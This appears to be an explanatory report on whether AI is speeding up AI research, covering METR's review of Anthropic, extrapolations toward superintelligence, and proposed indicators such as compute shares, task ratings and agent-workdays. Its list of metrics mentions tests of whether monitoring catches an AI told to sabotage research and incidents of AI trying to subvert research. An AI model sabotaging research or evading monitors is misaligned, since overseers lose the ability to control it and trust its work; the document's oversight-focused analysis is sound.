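In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls the company's "early warning threshold". Around the same time, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

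Cotra's reading is reasonable, but two details could change the answer. First, the threshold compares today's pace with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared it with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's progress may have been slow for part of that period. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Second, it is unclear whether AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it. If it must account for all of it, the relevant number is the progress multiplier of 1.7, which is below two.

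An index whose estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 cannot show on which day a company passed 2. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, as saying that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

### From twice as fast to much faster

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, because their work is only one of the inputs. Cotra's figure of about ten for this speedup is based on an estimate that methods are improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to produce that improvement. Cotra goes a little higher because researchers have already made some of the easier discoveries.

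A factor of ten here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. That helps more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research used the same idea in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in April 2026 and considered even a factor of four very unlikely at the time. Cotra cites the factor of 12 from Anthropic's staff polls as support, but these are self-reports of the kind METR has learned to distrust.

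Cotra also claims that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

How quickly this happens depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. In the invented example below, the pace is now 2, and the next doubling takes as much progress as two years used to bring. The pace stays constant until the required progress has been made, then doubles. The three rows differ only in how much more progress each later doubling needs.

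| Progress needed for each later doubling | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice as much | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Four times as much | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the pace would grow without limit within two years. Something would stop this growth, but perhaps not before AI had changed radically. In the bottom row, the pace takes seven years to reach 16 times its old level, and the next doubling would take another eight. One year of data from one company isn't enough to distinguish these rows, because they all begin the same way.

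The answer to METR's pilot question would also be yes in all three rows, if progress from 2018 to 2024 was about as fast as METR's later baseline. If the example started in January 2027, progress would be twice as fast as the old pace that year and at least four times as fast the next, an average of at least three times the old pace over the two years.

Lifland and colleagues all now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

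### The case against extrapolating

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth only in training computation, when companies also need computation for experiments. If AI helps researchers think up and code more experiments, a sensible company will buy more computation to run them. Tadepalli models progress in methods as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental computation to the power of 0.45.

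Suppose methods are improving three times as fast as before. If more labour were the only cause, labour would have to rise 7.4-fold. If labour and computation rose together, each would have to triple, and labour would account for 55% of the acceleration (on a logarithmic scale). Multiplying this 55% by METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's effect on labour. This is only an illustration, but it agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

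AI arguably deserves some of the credit for past gains from extra computation, because the company may have bought that computation after AI gave it more experiments worth running. Tadepalli's distinction still matters a lot for future gains, because a company can copy software at once but has to pay for chips and wait for them. Raising the pace from 2 to 4 would take much more computation as well as better models.

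How soon this limit would take effect is unclear. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observed that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, which can pay for a lot of computation. But if use of AI at OpenAI kept doubling every five weeks, a researcher at the 90th percentile would be using about $240,000 worth a day within six months. Even if the true cost were a tenth of the listed price, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before this use becomes unaffordable. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

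Cotra's argument already accounts for diminishing returns. As discoveries get harder, researchers need increasing help from AI just to maintain the new pace, since the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. Cotra expects better models to provide more than enough help. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no sign of strong diminishing returns so far. But the faster pace has lasted only about a year, and returns could diminish sharply once the easiest gains from automation are gone.

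The index may also distort the trend. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (its models get nearly everything right), so the scores depend on a shrinking number of hard questions. People also write new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and dprkay suspects that this tends to make progress look like a straight line on the index, however fast the models are really improving. Such a bias could hide an acceleration as easily as create one. METR replies that its conclusion rests on more than benchmarks, but most of the other evidence is secret.

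Tadepalli (2026) accepts METR's numbers but argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research need not lead quickly to AI that surpasses experts in every field. A company may need data from medicine, law or engineering that automated AI researchers can't produce, and METR's assessment provides no evidence on this. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, instead expects automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Tadepalli's argument is stronger as far as METR's evidence goes, because measuring well-specified tasks cannot show how quickly AI will learn other kinds of tasks.

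Finally, outsiders have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. They have some reason to, because people's accounts of secret data are more convincing when the data changed their minds. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the METR team was not unanimous, and Anthropic could decline its requests for information. McCandlish defends the redactions but accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let someone other than Anthropic decide who sees it.

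## Indicators proposed in place of single milestones

METR's study covered one company, Anthropic, for eleven weeks. To follow AI's role in research from month to month, outsiders would need figures that companies collect regularly and in the same way. A milestone, such as the first AI-written paper to pass review, happens only once, so it can't be used to track how much the systems improve before or after it.

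In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed fourteen metrics to track together. Each can change for reasons unrelated to automation, but those reasons differ from metric to metric. For example, higher chip prices raise compute's share of a company's spending, but they don't make researchers spend more of the day checking AI's work. If both figures rise, automation is a more likely explanation than if only one does.

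| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams; tests of whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given result |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
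| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how compute divides among uses; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Several of these, such as the sabotage tests and the record of defects, mainly concern whether people can still oversee the research.

### Measuring how far automation has gone

Software on researchers' computers would classify what is on the screen to measure how they divide their time between activities such as writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings, instructing AI and reviewing its output. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift towards instructing and reviewing as strong evidence of automation, but a change in the company's priorities could also alter how researchers spend their time. The software also can't record someone thinking about a problem on a walk, and such thinking may become a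 larger part of the job once AI writes the code.

The headcount would cover researchers by team and seniority, leaving out people who build products or work in sales or law. It is the hardest of these metrics to interpret. A fall could mean that fewer people can do the same research with AI, or that the company has run short of money. Headcount could also rise as automation advances, because each researcher becomes more valuable when AI does the routine work, and the company may want more of them until AI can do nearly everything. GovAI also proposes tracking the gap between the strongest and weakest performers, which could widen if some people use AI much better than others. But if the company judges performance by pay, a bidding war for a few famous researchers would widen the gap too.

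A company would report how much compute it uses for each stage of training, for experiments, for serving customers and for "internal inference", which includes running AI agents for its own staff. If internal inference grows faster than the compute used to serve customers, the company is probably automating its research and not just getting bigger. However, a drop in customer demand would produce the same pattern.

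These categories still don't show who designed the experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest pays for experiments, which a person or an agent could have planned. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by people and how much goes to those designed mainly by AI, which would show how far a company trusts AI's judgment.

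A permission list would record which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting a training run or releasing a model, and what approval each needs. If more actions need no approval, AI is probably doing more of the research alone. However, practice may differ from the company's listed rules. Staff might approve every request without reading it, in which case AI already has more freedom than the list indicates. If the company then dropped the approval step, the list would show a jump in automation even though the work had not changed.

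### When compute's share of spending misleads

The last of the metrics on automation is compute's share of research spending:

compute's share = (cost of compute for research ÷ all research spending) × 100

As AI takes over work that people used to do, a company is likely to spend a larger share of its budget on compute and a smaller share on salaries. Compute's share can also rise because the company wastes compute, trains a larger model or pays more for the same chips.

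Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute a year for research, at $6 million each, and spends $400 million on staff and everything else. Compute then accounts for $600 million of the $1 billion total, or 60%. The table shows two ways this share could rise to 69% the next year while other spending stays at $400 million.

| | Units of compute | Price per unit | Compute's share | Units used by AI agents |
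|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | $6 million | 60% | 5 |
| Compute becomes dearer | 100 | $9 million | 69% | 5 |
| Agents take over more work | 150 | $6 million | 69% | 55 |

In both cases the company spends $900 million of its $1.3 billion on compute, so that share doesn't show which case applies. The difference shows up in how the compute is distributed among uses, because agents use 5 units if only the price has changed and 55 if they have taken over more of the work. This check would fail if the agents became much more efficient. With a new model that needed a tenth of the compute for the same work, they could do ten times as much and still use 5 units.

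Such price changes do happen. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its amended filing to go public, attributed its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 partly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so the short-notice rentals made up about half. These sums cover the whole company, including the cost of serving customers, but anyone estimating Anthropic's research automation from its compute bill would have to remove the effect of price first.

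Comparing the share between companies is even riskier. Epoch AI used accounts and press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff in 2025, so compute made up 59% of the two combined. The same calculation gives 72% for Z.ai in the first half of that year and 75% for MiniMax in the first nine months. Lower pay alone could explain the difference, so these figures don't show that the two Chinese companies had automated more of their research than Anthropic.

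### A list of tasks in AI research

A company could also list the tasks that make up AI research and track how much of each AI does. Economists study automation this way with O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. But the tasks it lists for computer research scientists are as broad as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

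Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) offers a more detailed list for AI companies, with over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Running, for example, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working.

Epoch AI drew up the list from earlier studies and brainstorming. It split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. It also divided tasks more finely when they require "taste", such as deciding whether to try a training method at a larger scale, because people seem to disagree about them.

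Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it assists with parts of the task, while a person does most of the work. At 3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5 it needs little or no human involvement. When Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, it meant level 4 of this scale. Epoch AI's own ratings are outsiders' judgments, and it describes them as "quite subjective".

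The tasks on the list have no weights yet, so there is no agreed way to combine the sixty ratings into one figure. The simplest method would be to count the tasks that AI leads, but the result would depend on how finely the list divides the work. If AI leads 4 of 10 tasks, the figure is 40%. Splitting one of the AI-led tasks into four narrower ones that AI also leads would raise the figure to 7 of 13, or 54%, without any change in the research.

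Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would avoid that problem but create another. Once AI does a task, people spend almost no time on it, so its weight shrinks towards zero and the automated share falls. The weights would have to use hours from before AI arrived, as in the Amdahl's law calculation, and few companies are likely to have kept such records. Economists who use O\*NET face a similar choice of weights when they combine task ratings into a score for an occupation. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies and found that most build occupation-level measures from tasks, skills or job advertisements.

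Tasks also appear and disappear. People write memos to tell colleagues what an experiment found, but AI agents may share results in other ways, so a low rating for memo-writing wouldn't necessarily mean that people were still needed. New tasks are harder to handle because nobody can list them in advance. Epoch AI accepts that AI might eventually make progress by methods unlike anything human researchers do, which a list based on human work would miss. In the meantime, the list's compilers could publish results for both the original list and an updated one, so readers could see whether a change came from AI or from the revision.

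### Why experts disagree about the same indicators

Better data may not settle the argument about where automation leads. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop for researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In the workshop's report, published in January 2026, Toner and colleagues say participants talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

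A rise in AI's share of research tasks from 30% to 60% would be compatible with several views of what happens next. Some people expect an intelligence explosion, in which faster research soon overcomes whatever still needs people. Progress could also fizzle out, even as automation continues, if each round of research produces too little improvement to drive the next. Others expect the remaining human tasks to set the pace, as Amdahl's law implies. In the report's "expanding pie" model, people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't do, so they remain central even if progress is fast.

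Each side can also explain away evidence against it. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automates more tasks, sceptics can reply that these were the easiest to describe and check. Seeing no bottleneck is ambiguous too, since there may be none or AI may not have reached it yet.

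The disagreement lasts because these replies are reasonable. It would help if both sides wrote down in advance what they expected an indicator to show. For instance, someone who thinks AI will create more work for people could name the new kinds of human work that should appear within two years.

Even so, some indicators may change too late. Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering, through experiments and ideas, to strategy, and knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Full automation requires both ideas and strategy, so the most relevant data might arrive only shortly before it happens. Hiring figures could change even later, because a company can sideline its researchers long before it stops employing them.

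Progress may also rise very unevenly with automation. If people still do work that used to take 5% of the time, Amdahl's law limits research to 20 times its old speed (1 ÷ 0.05). Automating that work would raise the automated share only from 95% to 100%, but would remove the limit. Chan and colleagues warn that such a change could dramatically speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

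### What companies publish, and what it costs them

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on use. It reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of an agent running, for every human workday. Before June the ratio had been below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown a lot.

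The agent-workday measures time, so it can mislead much as lines of code can. If a new model did the same jobs in half the time, the ratio would halve.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list to sort the text its agents produced. Between January and August, their output grew in every category, with marked growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. That fits other evidence that people still set priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because an agent could choose the company's next big experiment in one sentence and then write 10,000 lines of code to run it.

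Several other metrics are at least partly public. AI companies regularly publish scores on research-related benchmarks and tests for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has published staff surveys and figures for code per engineer, and METR has published trials and surveys of uplift. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* covers staff numbers and compute, and includes a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI. No company appears to publish a regular breakdown of how its researchers spend their time, a full account of how it divides its compute, or a list of what its AI may do without approval.

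Much of this is due to secrecy. A breakdown of a company's compute would show rivals how large its resources are and what it is prioritizing, and Chan and colleagues rate it among the most sensitive of the fourteen metrics. They suggest that companies report such figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. Totals would give limited protection because there are so few leading companies. If three companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and calculate the average of the other two.

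Time-tracking intrudes on employees' privacy, because software that classifies their work has to monitor their screens. Reporting only medians for large teams would hide individuals' data from outsiders but not from their employer.

Companies also assess their own automation. They may understate it because they fear regulation, or overstate it to attract investors. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once. This is compatible with the definition, which allows for human direction, but OpenAI both wrote the definition and collected the data.

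Outside organisations could run the surveys or check the records, as METR did at Anthropic. Governments could also require disclosure, but Toner and colleagues warn that this might backfire. Some CSET workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally, and a legal duty could give the companies' lawyers more say over what the companies share.

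For outside forecasters, the main drawback is that fourteen metrics are harder to judge than a single milestone. Anyone can check whether a conference has accepted a paper, but the metrics can move in different directions, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Forecasters could instead ask about one published figure, such as whether OpenAI will report at least ten agent-workdays per human workday before July 2027. That question has a clear threshold and deadline, but OpenAI could change how it counts an agent's time or stop publishing the figure. Whoever writes the question would have to decide in advance how to resolve it in either case, and forecasters would have to predict OpenAI's disclosure policy as well as its use of AI.
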